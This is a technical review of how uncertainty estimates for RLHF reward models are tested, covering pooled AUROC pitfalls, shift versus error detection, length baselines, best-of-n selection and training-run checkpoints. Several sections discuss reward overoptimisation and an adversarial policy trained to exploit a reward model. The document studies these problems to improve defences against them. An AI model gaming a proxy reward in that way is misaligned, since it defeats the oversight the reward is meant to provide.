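$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1 .$$

A response with an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of −1 and a 16% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If those chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. In simulations with known means and variances, the anchored model recovered both. On real preference data, the anchors weakened the correlation between $r$ and $s$.

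The anchors came from an existing Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek judges, with thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of their scores. The derivation assumes that the anchors and the human comparisons reflect the same opinions. Splitting one judge's scores at two thresholds doesn't measure how much people disagree, so $s$ may partly reflect how hard it is to predict which category the judge will assign.

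These results are for reward models with 8 billion parameters. The human votes are the Chatbot Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The anchored rows give the range across the three anchor sources.

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | Human votes Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 0.203 | 0.234 |
| | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 0.275 |
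| | Variance head | 78.3% | 0.178 | 0.233 |
| | Variance head with anchors | 80.7–83.1% | 0.151–0.164 | 0.228–0.232 |
| HelpSteer2 | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 87.1% | 0.130 | 0.248 |
| | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 85.1% | 0.141 | 0.235 |
| | Variance head | 88.2% | 0.119 | 0.247 |
| | Variance head with anchors | 87.6–88.8% | 0.117–0.132 | 0.229–0.234 |

The anchors clearly helped on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the plain variance head had a better RewardBench Brier score than two of the three anchored versions. On human votes, no Brier score in the table is far below 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, and one model is above it. Some of the improvement probably comes from the judge's accuracy and not from a better-identified variance, since the Skywork model that supplied one set of anchors is 93.1% accurate on RewardBench.

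The table also bears on a claim by Hahami and colleagues that training on hard labels damages calibration, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label. Replacing vote shares with majority labels does this, and on MultiPref it made both Brier scores much worse. On HelpSteer2, however, it improved the Brier score on human votes. (Labels from one randomly chosen voter per pair are hard too, but they are right on average, so a large enough dataset would still lead to the true probabilities.)

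These Brier scores don't test whether $s$ itself is correct, because they depend on $s$ only through the preference probability. Some indirect evidence suggests that the anchored $s$ is useful. When Fang and colleagues used their anchored models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, ranking by a low quantile of the predicted distribution led to higher gold scores than ranking by a higher quantile. A direct test would collect ratings of the same response from many people on a fixed scale and compare their spread with $s$. Even a perfect match would show only that $s$ is calibrated as a measure of disagreement among people, and extrapolation errors would need a separate test.

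## Choosing held-out prompts, and telling error detection from shift detection

A reward model makes extrapolation errors on inputs that its preference data did not cover, so a test for these errors needs such inputs. They usually look different from the preference data, and reward models usually do worse on them. A signal that responds only to the difference in appearance will therefore be higher, on average, where the errors are, which raises its score on many tests. The size of this increase depends on which inputs the tester chooses and whether the tester pools them before computing the score.

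### From random held-out prompts to corrupted text

Studies use five main kinds of test input, ordered here by their distance from the training data.

| Test inputs | Example | What a signal could use to pass without detecting extrapolation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out prompts | A tenth of the prompts, set aside before training | Close pairs, hard topics, noisy labels |
| Held-out topics or sources | Train on Reddit posts, test on news | Vocabulary and layout |
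| Another dataset | Train on UltraFeedback, test on RewardBench, as in *RewardUQ* | Formatting, type of task, the habits of the language models that wrote the responses |
| Another language or task | Train on English, test on French; train on chat, test on arithmetic | Characters and common words, response length |
| Corrupted text | Replace words at random | Implausible word sequences |

Random held-out prompts produce few extrapolation errors, because the training data covered similar prompts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* likewise uses examples from the training distribution to adjust its uncertainty intervals. It proves that the intervals contain the true reward at the promised rate if new responses are exchangeable with those examples (roughly, if shuffling the two sets together would not change any probabilities). But the uncertainty estimates are meant to address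 the responses that policies produce outside that distribution during training, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

Testers should split the data by prompt. A Reddit post with several summaries gives several comparisons, and if any of them are in the training set, the reward model has already been trained on that post.

Holding out one topic from a dataset is a cleaner test than switching to a new dataset, because the annotators, the formatting and the language models that wrote the responses stay the same. The tester can also put the topic back and see whether the errors go away. Switching datasets can also change what the annotators wanted. If one group preferred brief answers and another preferred thorough ones, a reward model trained on the first group's labels will be "wrong" on many of the second group's pairs, and more data from the first group wouldn't help.

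With each step down the table, the shift gets easier to detect and the reward model tends to make more errors. A signal that detects only the shift will therefore appear to get better at detecting errors.

### Why pooling rewards shift detection

Suppose a tester mixes several groups of cases, such as datasets. Group $g$ has $e_g$ errors and $c_g$ correct cases, and the totals are $E$ and $C$. Let $A_{gh}$ be the probability that a random error from group $g$ has higher uncertainty than a random correct case from group $h$, with ties counted as half. AUROC compares every error with every correct case, so we can sort those comparisons by group:

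$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{\sum_{g} \frac{e_g c_g}{EC}\,A_{gg}}_{\text{within groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{g \neq h} \frac{e_g c_h}{EC}\,A_{gh}}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The weights sum to one. $A_{gg}$ is the within-group AUROC for group $g$. The other terms compare errors in one group with correct cases in another, and a signal can score well on those terms just by being higher in the group with more errors.

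A test set might contain 1,000 familiar cases, 10% of them errors, and 1,000 shifted cases, 50% of them errors. That gives 600 errors and 1,400 correct cases, or 840,000 comparisons between an error and a correct case. The table shows how three signals score on these cases. One indicates only which dataset a case came from. Another detects errors moderately well but has the same distribution of values in both datasets. The last detects errors moderately well within each dataset but is always higher on shifted cases.

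| Error from | Correct case from | Comparisons | Share | Dataset only | Errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 90,000 | 11% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shifted | Shifted | 250,000 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shifted | Familiar | 450,000 | 54% | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Familiar | Shifted | 50,000 | 6% | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | 840,000 | | **0.74** | **0.70** | **0.82** |

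The dataset-only signal has an AUROC of 0.5 within each dataset but 0.74 when the datasets are pooled, which is higher than the pooled AUROC of the signal that detects errors. This happens because more than half of the pooled comparisons pair an error from the shifted dataset with a correct case from the familiar one, and the dataset-only signal ranks the error higher in all of them.

The pooled figure also depends on the proportion of shifted cases. With 100 shifted cases instead of 1,000, the dataset-only signal scores 0.64, and with 10,000 it scores 0.57. At these error rates, its maximum is 0.75, with 600 shifted cases. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes a classifier's inputs in use as a mixture of familiar and shifted cases in an unknown proportion. A developer who doesn't know the proportion can't know which of these figures applies.

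Switching to AUGRC doesn't solve the problem, because at a given accuracy it depends only on AUROC.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how often a reward model errs on shifted inputs and how well a score detects the shift. They tested a public OpenAssistant reward model on summary comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues, which resemble the model's training data. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German, one language at a time.

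To detect the translations, they borrowed the energy score from image classification:

$$u(x,y,y') = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}\big).$$

For a reward model, this number is always within 0.7 of the negative of the higher of the two rewards. It is high when both responses get low rewards, so two poor English summaries can also look "shifted".

The fourth column below shows their AUROC for detecting translated pairs. The last column shows the AUROC that a perfect translation detector would get for detecting reward-model errors, calculated here from their accuracies, assuming equal numbers of English and translated pairs.

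| Translated part | Accuracy | ECE | Energy score's AUROC for translation | Perfect translation detector's AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 0.145 | – | – |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 0.108 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 0.200 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.198 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The energy score detects full translation fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. But even perfect detection of translation would barely help find errors, because the reward model is wrong on 28% of the English pairs and only 36% of the translated ones. If the energy score is unrelated to errors within each language, its AUROC for detecting errors would be about 0.52. LeVine and colleagues present the method as a way to identify when a reward model can't reliably judge responses, but their accuracy figures don't support using it to decide which judgements are wrong.

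LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing words with a set probability, repeating each experiment ten times. With mild scrambling of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Results on the translated text were similar to those with about 15% of words scrambled. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original text. They acknowledge that the original labels may no longer hold for such text. If the labels are meaningless, accuracy will be about 50% however good the reward model is, and a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% will look perfectly calibrated.

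The translations would support a much stronger test, because every translated pair has an English original. Start with the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly in English. It will rank some of them wrongly in French, and the question is whether its uncertainty is higher on those than on the French pairs that it still gets right. All of the pairs being compared are in French, so recognising French would not help. (A bad translation can also turn the better summary into the worse one, so somebody would need to check a sample.)

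### Filtering and simulated shift

The two tests by Lou and colleagues show the difference between error detection and shift detection within a single paper.

In the filtering test, dropping the uncertain cases from 2,000 held-out prompts raised accuracy on the rest, whether uncertainty was measured by predicted variance or by ensemble disagreement. This test measures error detection rather than shift detection, because it counts the reward model's actual errors on a single dataset.

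A filtering curve can still improve just because the uncertainty estimate recognizes hard topics. If the reward model is right on 90% of chat pairs and 70% of mathematics pairs, and the two are equally common, discarding all the mathematics raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. A topic classifier could achieve the same gain without detecting which pairs within a topic the reward model gets wrong. Drawing a separate filtering curve for each topic fixes this.

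Their simulated-shift test has no error labels. They compared the average uncertainty on ordinary prompts with that on arithmetic prompts, and the appendix lists three examples of each. The arithmetic examples are multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124, and each response is a bare number, correct in all three cases. If the reward model gave those responses high scores, it made no error, and its high uncertainty was a false alarm.

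The ordinary examples also differ from the arithmetic in irrelevant ways. Lou and colleagues took them from HelpSteer 2, the dataset they trained the reward model on, and chose ones with consistent scores. The responses in these examples are longer and written in sentences. A signal could therefore pass the test by responding to digits, to short responses, or to anything absent from the training set.

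*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* compares whole datasets, and its definition of uncertainty makes the comparison hard to interpret. Its reward model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The uncertainty of a dataset is the average overlap between the distributions of its responses. When two responses have the same $\sigma$, their overlap is

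$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the overlap is 1 if the means are equal and 0.14 if they are four points apart. A dataset of equally good answers can therefore get the highest possible uncertainty even if every score is exactly right.

The test uses the chat section of RewardBench as the familiar dataset and compares it with five others: two mathematical, one legal, one Chinese and one Japanese. The new model's uncertainty was lower on chat than on the other five. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models gave similar uncertainties on all six, and the paper counts this as a failure to recognise epistemic uncertainty.

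But the paper's accuracy results suggest that similar uncertainties may sometimes be right. The ensemble correctly ranked 96.1% of RewardBench's chat pairs and 96.4% of its reasoning pairs, which consist of code and mathematics. The new model did about as well on both, but on Chat Hard, a section of trickier chat pairs, its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. On equal numbers of reasoning and Chat Hard pairs, a signal that flagged all the reasoning pairs as unfamiliar and passed all the Chat Hard pairs as ordinary chat would have an AUROC of 0.21 for the new model's errors, far worse than chance. The paper does not report uncertainty on Chat Hard, and it gives no accuracy for the five outside datasets.

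| Test | Positives, or what the test compares | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues, energy score | Translated or scrambled pairs | Shift detection |
| Lou and colleagues, filtering | Wrong rankings on held-out prompts | Error detection, including recognition of hard topics |
| Lou and colleagues, arithmetic | Average uncertainty on two kinds of input | Shift detection |
| *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, six datasets | Average uncertainty on each dataset | Shift detection, partly mixed with how much the rewards in a dataset vary |

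### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

The tests above assume that a good uncertainty signal should detect a shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that there is no reason to expect this. They examine the common practice of using the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier, usually an image classifier, to detect inputs from another distribution.

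They divide the methods into two families. Uncertainty-based methods measure the classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign. Feature-based methods, which work like the last-layer distance, check whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained to separate trucks from cars may label a dog a truck with high confidence, because its training didn't require features that distinguish dogs from vehicles.

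They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. To see whether a better detector could fix this, they trained linear classifiers on the features of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. On a hard dataset, even this "Oracle" had an AUROC below 0.95 with their largest network. No detector that uses the same features can recover information that the network has discarded.

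Uncertainty-based methods failed by giving high uncertainty to familiar images of several objects, where more than one label was right, and low uncertainty to many unfamiliar images. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The results were worse on text, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task.

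That last result is not necessarily bad for a study of reward-model errors, though. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the language model could be both confident and right on it. Li and colleagues count every confident prediction on SNLI as a missed shift, while a test of error detection would count only the wrong ones as misses.

They also argue that as the amount of familiar data grows without limit, the range of models that fit it shrinks to nothing, and so does epistemic uncertainty as usually computed, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with a Bayesian final layer, more training data made the detector worse. Last-layer distance on a reward model has a similar problem. Where the data dominate the matrix $M$, a hundred times as many Reddit comparisons of the same kind would make the uncertainty about ten times smaller, even on news, although nobody has labelled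 any news. The ranking would barely change, so AUROC might not show a problem, but intervals based on that uncertainty would become far too narrow if the reward model's errors on news did not shrink too.

Training a network to detect shifts can also make it less accurate on shifted inputs. One common technique trains a network to be uncertain on a set of outside images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their benchmarks of new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with noise and other distortions. A reward-model developer who selects signals by how well they detect shifts could likewise get better detection but lower accuracy on shifted inputs.

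Testing shift detection makes more sense for some image classifiers than for reward models. A classifier of cats and dogs is always wrong about an aeroplane, because it has no label for one, so every input of a new kind is an error. A reward model that compares two responses is right about half the time even when it guesses. Suppose it never errs on familiar pairs and guesses on shifted ones. A detector that flags exactly the shifted pairs then catches every error, but half of its flags are false alarms. Its AUROC for errors is 0.83 with equal numbers of familiar and shifted pairs, and rises to 0.98 with ten familiar pairs for each shifted one, although half of the flags are still false alarms.

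### When recognising the shift is still useful

Shift detection can still be useful. In the example with 2,000 cases, flagging everything from the shifted dataset catches 500 of the 600 errors, and half of the flagged cases are errors, compared with 30% of cases overall. A developer would benefit from sending the flagged cases to a stronger judge. Between-group comparisons are therefore informative if the reward model fails more often on shifted inputs.

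The benefit depends on the difference in error rates, which the developer has to measure. That difference was small in LeVine and colleagues' data. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that, for image classifiers, existing scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs worked poorly for deciding which predictions to keep. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods known to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones.

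The developer may also already know each prompt's source. If the application records that a prompt is in Japanese or came through the coding tool, scoring each prompt by its source's error rate gives the same pooled AUROC of 0.74 without an uncertainty estimate. Uncertainty is worth computing only if it detects shifts that nobody has recorded, or errors within a source.

Recognising an unusual prompt doesn't help best-of-n sampling, because every candidate answers the same prompt. If the uncertainty depends only on the prompt, subtracting it lowers every candidate's score equally and the same response wins. It doesn't help in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, either. As *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes it, GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation.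 The subtraction removes any penalty that is the same for the whole group.

Recognising unusual responses can still help, because candidates for the same prompt may differ in how unusual they are. This matters most for responses from optimised policies. But it will help only if the unusual candidates are the overrated ones, and a tester has to compare responses to the same prompt to find out whether they are.

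### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to report AUROC within each group. These values can be averaged into a single number, with each group weighted by its number of error-correct comparisons, $e_g c_g$. In the example above, the dataset-only signal then gets 0.5 and the other two signals get 0.7. The between-group terms belong in a separate column, since a developer who routes cases to a stronger judge will want them too.

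Testers have to decide what counts as a group. Averaging over datasets removes differences between datasets, but a mathematics dataset may still mix easy arithmetic with hard proofs, and a signal can do well there by separating the two. Sensible groups are those a simple classifier could pick out, such as source, language and type of task. For best-of-n sampling, each prompt should be its own group. This requires many responses per prompt, such as the 32 answers to each checkable question in the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

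A tester can also include all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar prompts and correct or incorrect reward-model scores. In *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), the goal of a failure detector for image classifiers is to accept correct predictions on both familiar and mildly shifted images and to reject all errors. Unfamiliar prompts that the reward model scores correctly and familiar prompts that it scores incorrectly distinguish error detection from shift detection. RewardBench probably provides both for the models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, which are accurate on reasoning and close to chance on Chat Hard.

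With enough cases in each cell, the tester can equalise the error rates. In the example, this means keeping all 100 familiar errors and a random 100 of the 900 familiar correct cases, so that half of each group are errors. The dataset-only signal then has a pooled AUROC of exactly 0.5. Balancing has a drawback, which is that it penalises a signal for being higher on shifted cases even if the signal also detects errors. The signal with both abilities drops to 0.64, although its AUROC within each group is 0.7. Within-group AUROC avoids this and discards no data, so balancing is mainly useful when a tester needs a single pooled test set. (Precision on a balanced set means nothing, because the tester chose the error rate.)

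Grouping doesn't remove differences in length and style. To control for these, a tester can match each error with a correct case from the same group that has about the same length, similar formatting and the same source language model, then count how often the error has the higher uncertainty, which would be half the time by chance.

Matching can also hide real error detection. If a reward model errs because it overrates long responses, a signal that rises with length does detect some of its errors. Testers should therefore report the result before and after matching. A large drop after matching on length means the signal depends mostly on length, so a developer could get most of its benefit by counting words.

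### Length bias and simple baselines

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that answer length can badly distort such a test. They tested eight uncertainty methods on question answering, using four language models, four datasets and seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. They also included two trivial baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in the answer.

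When word overlap with a reference answer or similarity of embeddings decided correctness, the length baselines were competitive with real uncertainty methods. When a language model judged correctness, the length baselines came last. This is because some of the overlap measures penalise long answers, and so do some uncertainty methods. The probability of a whole answer, for example, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.11 for ten tokens and about 0.0000000002 for a hundred. Both the labels and the uncertainty scores then count long answers as bad, and their agreement looks like error detection. On 450 answers that people had also labelled, the language-model judges agreed best with the human labels.

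Their analysis separates this problem from ordinary label noise. Let $t$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $n$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty, their formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (t+n-1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With $t = n = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and 0.70 as 0.66. Every signal looks worse, but their ranking stays the same as long as $t+n$ is above 1. If the mistakes and the uncertainty both depend on length, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low by an amount that differs between signals, which can change their ranking.

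The same can happen in a synthetic test of a reward model, where the gold model provides the labels. Suppose the gold model scores long responses too low. The proxy will then seem to overrate them, and any signal that rises with length will seem to detect those errors. Length is the easiest shared factor to measure, but Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could have a similar effect. They also warn against using the same language model both to judge answers and to compute the uncertainty.

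A tester can check for these shortcuts by treating each of them as an uncertainty signal and computing its AUROC:

| Baseline | How to compute it | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Tokens in the response, or the difference in tokens for a pair | Length bias in the proxy or in the labels |
| Perplexity | $\exp\big(-\tfrac1L \sum_i \log p_i\big)$, where $p_i$ is a language model's probability for token $i$ of $L$ | Unusual or garbled wording |
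| Embedding distance | Distance from the training responses, using the language model as it was before reward training | Unfamiliar content |
| Dataset classifier | The output of a logistic regression trained to tell familiar from shifted inputs | The source of the input |

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it removes the automatic effect of length. Both answers in the example above have a perplexity of 1.25. Computing perplexity with a better language model doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting unfamiliar text. In one of the image experiments by Li and colleagues, a statistical model that fitted the familiar data more closely was worse at detecting unfamiliar data.

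The embedding distance should come from the language model before reward training, so that it contains no information about preferences. If a last-layer distance from the finished reward model detects errors no better than this embedding distance, reward training has added nothing to the last-layer distance that helps find errors.

The dataset classifier is Li and colleagues' Oracle, used for a different purpose. Unlike any practical signal, it is trained on examples of the shifted inputs. But it is given no error labels, so its pooled AUROC measures how well errors in this test set can be detected by recognising the source alone. The tester should train it on prompts that are not in the test set.

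The reward model may err more often on longer responses in one dataset and less often in another, so the tester also has to choose each baseline's direction on separate cases. Otherwise a baseline with an AUROC of 0.3 would look useless, although reversing it gives 0.7.

Baselines will probably be hard to beat. The medical-imaging benchmark used the same classifier for every confidence score where possible, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the classifier's own top probability. This agrees with what Jaeger and colleagues found on a wider range of images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier evaluations, and notes that scores based on feature distance are meant more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for detecting mistakes.

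Finally, an uncertainty signal might beat each baseline separately and still only combine the information in them. To check, the tester can add the dataset, length, perplexity and embedding distance to the earlier regression on the margin, and see whether the uncertainty signal still improves it. For example, if adding ensemble disagreement raises the within-group AUROC on shifted prompts from 0.62 to 0.70, the ensemble is detecting errors there that the simpler measures miss. If the AUROC stays at 0.62, the ensemble adds nothing to the simpler measures, which don't require training several reward models.

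## Testing on responses produced by optimisation

The tests so far all use responses collected without consulting the proxy. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour responses that the proxy scores highly. An uncertainty signal can separate right scores from wrong ones on ordinary responses and still be low on optimised responses that the proxy scores wrongly. Testers therefore need to try the signal on optimised responses to find out whether it would prevent overoptimisation.

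### How selection changes the errors

In a simple case from Gao and colleagues, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. If the noise has a quarter of the gold scores' variance, the proxy overrates a randomly drawn response half the time, the highest-scoring of 16 responses about 80% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 94% of the time. The proxy is the same throughout, but choosing the response with the highest proxy score selects for positive noise as well as quality.

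The winners' errors are therefore an unrepresentative sample of the proxy's errors. Nearly all of them are overstatements, so it matters less that ensemble disagreement and last-layer distance don't show whether a score is too high or too low. They also all occur at the top of the proxy's range. An uncertainty measure can have an AUROC of 0.7 over all responses but 0.5, no better than chance, among the top 1%, and best-of-n sampling chooses only from the top.

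In this simple case, the winner's gold score still rises with n, from 1.6 standard deviations above average at n = 16 to 2.9 at n = 1,000. Noise like this makes optimisation less efficient but doesn't make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy also makes some much larger errors, which can be very rare. If the proxy greatly overrates one response in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 responses will contain about one of them. Best-of-1,000 sampling will draw at least one for 63% of prompts, and will then choose it.

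### Collecting optimised responses

For best-of-n sampling, the tester draws a large pool of $N$ responses to each prompt from the starting policy and scores every response with the proxy, the gold model and the uncertainty signal. The same pool can then serve for every n up to $N$. Coste and colleagues use an estimator that averages over all possible subsets of size n. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let $g_{(i)}$ be the gold score of the response in position $i$. The expected gold score of the winner is

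$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_{(i)} .$$

With four responses and n = 2, the weights on the second, third and fourth are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Replacing $g_{(i)}$ with the uncertainty or the overstatement gives the winner's average uncertainty or overstatement. Even with this shortcut, the method takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

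These averages show how uncertainty and error change with n, but not whether the signal could have prevented a bad choice. To test this, the tester can take the 20 responses with the highest proxy scores for each prompt and compute the within-group AUROC, treating each prompt as a group. The raw proxy score is an important baseline because it is also higher on overrated responses.

Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses that the starting policy wrote. Distance from that policy is usually measured by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This grows slowly, reaching only 8.4 at n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning can move much further, producing text that the starting policy would practically never write. In most of the reinforcement-learning runs by Coste and colleagues, the KL divergence stayed below 150, though they estimated it differently.

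A tester should therefore also save checkpoints from a training run, some from before the gold score peaks and some from well after. Each checkpoint should answer the same held-out prompts several times. Reusing responses logged during training takes less compute, but they usually answer different prompts at each step, so a change in uncertainty may just reflect a harder batch.

The test result also depends on whether the reward in that run included the uncertainty signal. If it did, training pushed the policy away from responses with high uncertainty, and the signal will miss many of the remaining errors. In the runs by Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, ensemble variance rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised the average score of five reward models, but by only about 20% when it maximised that average minus a variance penalty. The smaller rise shows that the policy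 learned to avoid disagreement between the reward models, but gold scores are needed to tell whether it also avoided errors. A thorough test would collect responses from both kinds of run.

### Uncertainty during a training run

Zhang and colleagues tested their last-layer distance on responses from training runs with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran the experiment once on HH-RLHF and once on Reddit summaries, using gold models with 13 billion parameters and a proxy and a policy with 7 billion each. They drew the proxy's training labels from the gold model's probabilities and mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. Each run lasted 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to encourage severe overoptimisation.

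Every ten steps, they logged the policy's responses and computed the proxy score, the gold score and the uncertainty. They compared the last-layer distance with disagreement in two ensembles, one of three 7-billion-parameter reward models and one of three 3-billion-parameter reward models. The smaller ensemble has roughly as many parameters in total as the single proxy.

The last-layer distance generally rose over training and as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement in the 3-billion-parameter ensemble followed the gap less closely, especially on Reddit summaries, where it did not rise steadily. An ensemble of five such models did no better than one of three. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the last-layer distance captures the gap and outperforms ensembles of comparable size.

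The comparison with the ensemble doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty method, because the reward models also differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models did not learn the preferences well. They do not claim superiority over the 7-billion-parameter ensemble, which they included only for completeness.

They also do not describe putting the proxy and gold scores on the same scale, so the size of the gap at each step depends partly on the units. Some of the widening must be real error, though, because the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose.

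A more serious problem is that both uncertainty and error rise over a training run, and they can do so for unrelated reasons.

### Two quantities that rise together

In a hypothetical test, ten checkpoints each produce 1,000 responses. Average uncertainty and average error both rise by 0.2 from one checkpoint to the next. Within each checkpoint, the uncertainty and error of individual responses vary around those averages with independent noise of standard deviation one. Uncertainty therefore can't be used to identify which responses within a checkpoint the proxy overrates.

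The trend alone has a variance of 0.33 across the ten checkpoints. The noise adds 1 to the variance for single responses but only 0.001 for an average of 1,000. The correlation between uncertainty and error is therefore $0.33/1.33 = 0.25$ for the pooled responses and $0.33/0.331 = 0.997$ for the checkpoint averages. The number of the checkpoint makes a useful baseline:

| Correlation with error | Uncertainty signal | Checkpoint number |
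|---|---|---|
| Ten checkpoint averages | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| All 10,000 responses pooled | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Within a checkpoint | 0 | Undefined, because it is constant |

A signal that cannot detect any individual error can still give an almost perfect straight line when its averages are plotted by checkpoint. The checkpoint number alone predicts error as well as this signal does on the averages, and twice as well on the pooled responses. Response length would also look like a good uncertainty signal if the policy's responses grew longer during training.

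Zhang and colleagues plot uncertainty against the gap between the two scores, but they give no correlation coefficient and do not say whether each point is one response or a batch average. They trained with batches of 64, and in the example above, averages of 64 responses would still have a correlation of 0.95. Their plots are good evidence that uncertainty rises during overoptimisation, but they can't show that it is higher on the overrated responses at any given step.

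An uncertainty penalty has an effect only if it differs between responses, because subtracting the same amount from every response's reward doesn't change how they rank. The tester should therefore compute the correlation or AUROC within each checkpoint, and preferably within each prompt at each checkpoint.

A rising trend can still help a developer decide when to stop training, but only if the signal turns upwards at the right time. This is a harder test than a high correlation over the whole run, because the checkpoint number, which rises steadily, would fail it. On Reddit summaries, Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, another method that estimates uncertainty from the proxy's embeddings. Its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores were still similar. The last-layer distance did not rise until later. This favours the last-layer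 distance for deciding when to stop, but it is a single comparison. A developer who has no gold score also needs a threshold that carries over from one run to the next, so the test needs several runs, with the threshold chosen on some and tested on the others.

### Responses from an adversarial policy

Researchers can look for the proxy's errors directly instead of waiting for optimisation to find them. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores well and a second scores badly. It then uses such responses as extra training data for a more robust reward model.

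Before that, they tested whether uncertainty indicates poor quality. They trained two reward models on preferences from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, and standardised the scores. Their measure of uncertainty was

$$U = r_1 - \lambda r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $r_2$ the score from the other, and $\lambda$ a weight that is typically above one. On ordinary responses, the correlation between $U$ and the gold score was −0.05. On responses from the adversarial policy, it was −0.70. Bukharin and colleagues infer that uncertainty is a useful indicator of quality when it is high but gives little information when it is low. They add that subtracting it from the reward throughout training may therefore add noise.

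That may be true, but the two correlations are weak evidence for it. One reason is that the test responses come from a policy trained to raise $U$ while keeping $r_1$ high. Bad responses that both reward models score highly have a low $U$, so training did not favour them. The test set therefore over-represents errors that the signal can detect relative to those it misses.

$U$ also varies more on the adversarial responses, which would strengthen the correlation even if the underlying relationship were the same. This probably doesn't explain the whole change, because with the same slope and noise, $U$ would have to be about 20 times as spread out on the adversarial responses to move the correlation from −0.05 to −0.70.

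The definition of $U$ is a bigger problem. Bukharin and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ among 8, 10 and 12 for their attacks, but they do not say which value they used for the two correlations. With $\lambda = 10$ and a correlation of 0.8 between the two reward models' scores, $U$ has a correlation of −0.998 with $r_2$. $U$ then ranks responses almost exactly as the second model's score does, but in reverse, so it hardly measures disagreement. A correlation of −0.70 with the gold score would mean that the second reward model tends to give low scores to bad responses written to score highly on the first. That is useful to know, but a single independent reward model would detect those responses just as well without an uncertainty estimate.

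With that $\lambda$, the correlation of −0.05 on ordinary responses is puzzling, because it would mean that a trained reward model's scores were almost unrelated to the gold scores. With $\lambda = 1$, a correlation near zero is expected, because any quality that both models reward cancels out of $r_1 - r_2$.

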